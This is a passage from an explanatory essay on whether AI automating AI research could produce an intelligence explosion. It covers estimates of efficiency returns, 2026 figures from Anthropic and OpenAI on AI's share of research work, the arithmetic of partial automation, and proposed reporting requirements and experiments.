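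Tadepalli gave the first measurement half the weight because running costs determine how many AI researchers a company can afford. This is a sensible reason, but he could have chosen other weights. If he had weighted all four measurements equally, the efficiency returns would have been 0.92, below the threshold.

The last row may also deserve more attention than its small weight suggests. The study behind it retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, and found that most of the gain between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help more as systems get larger. If computing power stopped growing, some of that gain might stop too. Eth and Davidson lowered their estimate because of the same worry about fixed hardware.

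The simulation is more useful for showing what to measure. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress alone would reduce the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs by 45 per cent on average, while learning all five other inputs together would reduce it by 24 per cent. The rest of the uncertainty depends on how the inputs combine. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

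That ranking also depends on the model, because it can't include inputs the model leaves out. But it gives companies a specific reason to publish how quickly their best AI systems are becoming cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance.

### The loop in 2026

By 2026, AI had begun to do some of the work of improving AI, so researchers no longer had to study the loop only by analogy with human research. In *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) broke the loop into links and asked how strong each one was. Two of the nine economists behind the paper summarised the results in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026). They were most uncertain about how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better software.

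They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They discussed several reasons it might fade, including shortages of data and computing power, but did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They called their estimates "very loose" and a first draft.

METR's note also explains why public claims about the loop are hard to compare. Some people use "self-improvement" for any help AI gives with AI research. Others reserve the term for faster-than-exponential growth, or for AI that needs no human help. The loop has already started by the first definition, but that does not tell us whether it will accelerate.

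Most of the figures come from AI companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, which is speeding up its work, but that full self-improvement is "not inevitable". Favaro and Wright (2026), also writing for Anthropic, sorted the company's research into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the staff time it took. They reported that Anthropic's model Claude led under 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, with people supervising.

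The change is striking, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Tadepalli could not use the data to estimate capability because the company published neither the list of tasks nor the rating for each. An outsider can't tell whether AI had taken over central parts of the research or many routine ones.

OpenAI instead measured how much its median researcher spent each day on AI coding agents. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes a chart showing that the amount rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

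Researchers might spend that money on many more experiments of little value, so neither spending nor a share of the work measures how much faster the research produces better models.

Outsiders cannot yet see a clear acceleration. Epoch's index of AI capabilities rose in 2026 at roughly the same pace as it had since 2024. But the models released by September came from research that began earlier, when AI led much less of the work, so any effect of the 26 per cent may not have appeared yet. Companies have also kept adding staff and computers, which makes AI's contribution hard to isolate.

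### Does a weak loop predict a strong one?

Even an accurate measurement of the loop's strength in 2026 might be a poor guide to its strength later. Suppose research needs every task in fixed proportions and AI does its share instantly and at no cost. If AI does 26 per cent of the work, people can spend all their time on the other 74 per cent, and research becomes 1.35 times as fast. Research becomes twice as fast if AI does 50 per cent, ten times as fast at 90 per cent and a hundred times as fast at 99 per cent.

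Automating the first quarter of the work therefore adds only 35 per cent to the speed, while going from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies it by ten. A straight-line extrapolation from the early stages would badly underestimate the later ones. These are upper limits, since AI takes time and money to run and people still check its work. We should expect a small effect so far whether or not the loop eventually becomes strong.

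Progress could also be slower than extrapolation suggests. As AI takes over the easier tasks, those that remain may be the ones it finds hardest, and its share of tasks might stop rising at 70 per cent. Eth and Davidson also expect the returns to research effort to fall eventually, as software approaches the best that the hardware allows, but they found no good reason to think this limit is only slightly above human ability.

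Another problem is that the returns were estimated from a period when human staff and computing power were growing together by a factor of two to four each year. Economists first applied Jones's equation to whole economies, where research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In an explosion, the number of researchers might grow a thousandfold while computing power stayed the same. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation sets no limit on how much work researchers can do at once, so it implies that enough of them could make almost unlimited progress in five minutes. Real researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

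Ord shows that the difficulty would remain even with perfect data. Whether growth reaches infinity at a fixed date depends on the whole future course of the curve, and slow growth at one stage can give way to faster growth later. If the monthly growth rate rose from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent, we would know that progress was accelerating, but not whether it would keep accelerating or settle at a high, steady rate. He still counts such measurements as evidence, particularly if we also know whether the returns are rising or falling and how much shorter the loop can get.

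Ord therefore suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. If training a new model kept taking as long as before, that would be a reason to expect the acceleration to level off, even if AI did more of the research each month. That reason would weaken if training times fell with every model.

Experiments could provide evidence that we can't get from watching the industry. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. If groups with small budgets did nearly as well as the others, fixed hardware would be less of an obstacle to an explosion. They also propose testing whether improvements found in small models still work in large ones. The most informative version of that test requires training a model as large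 as the best ones, which only a few companies can afford.
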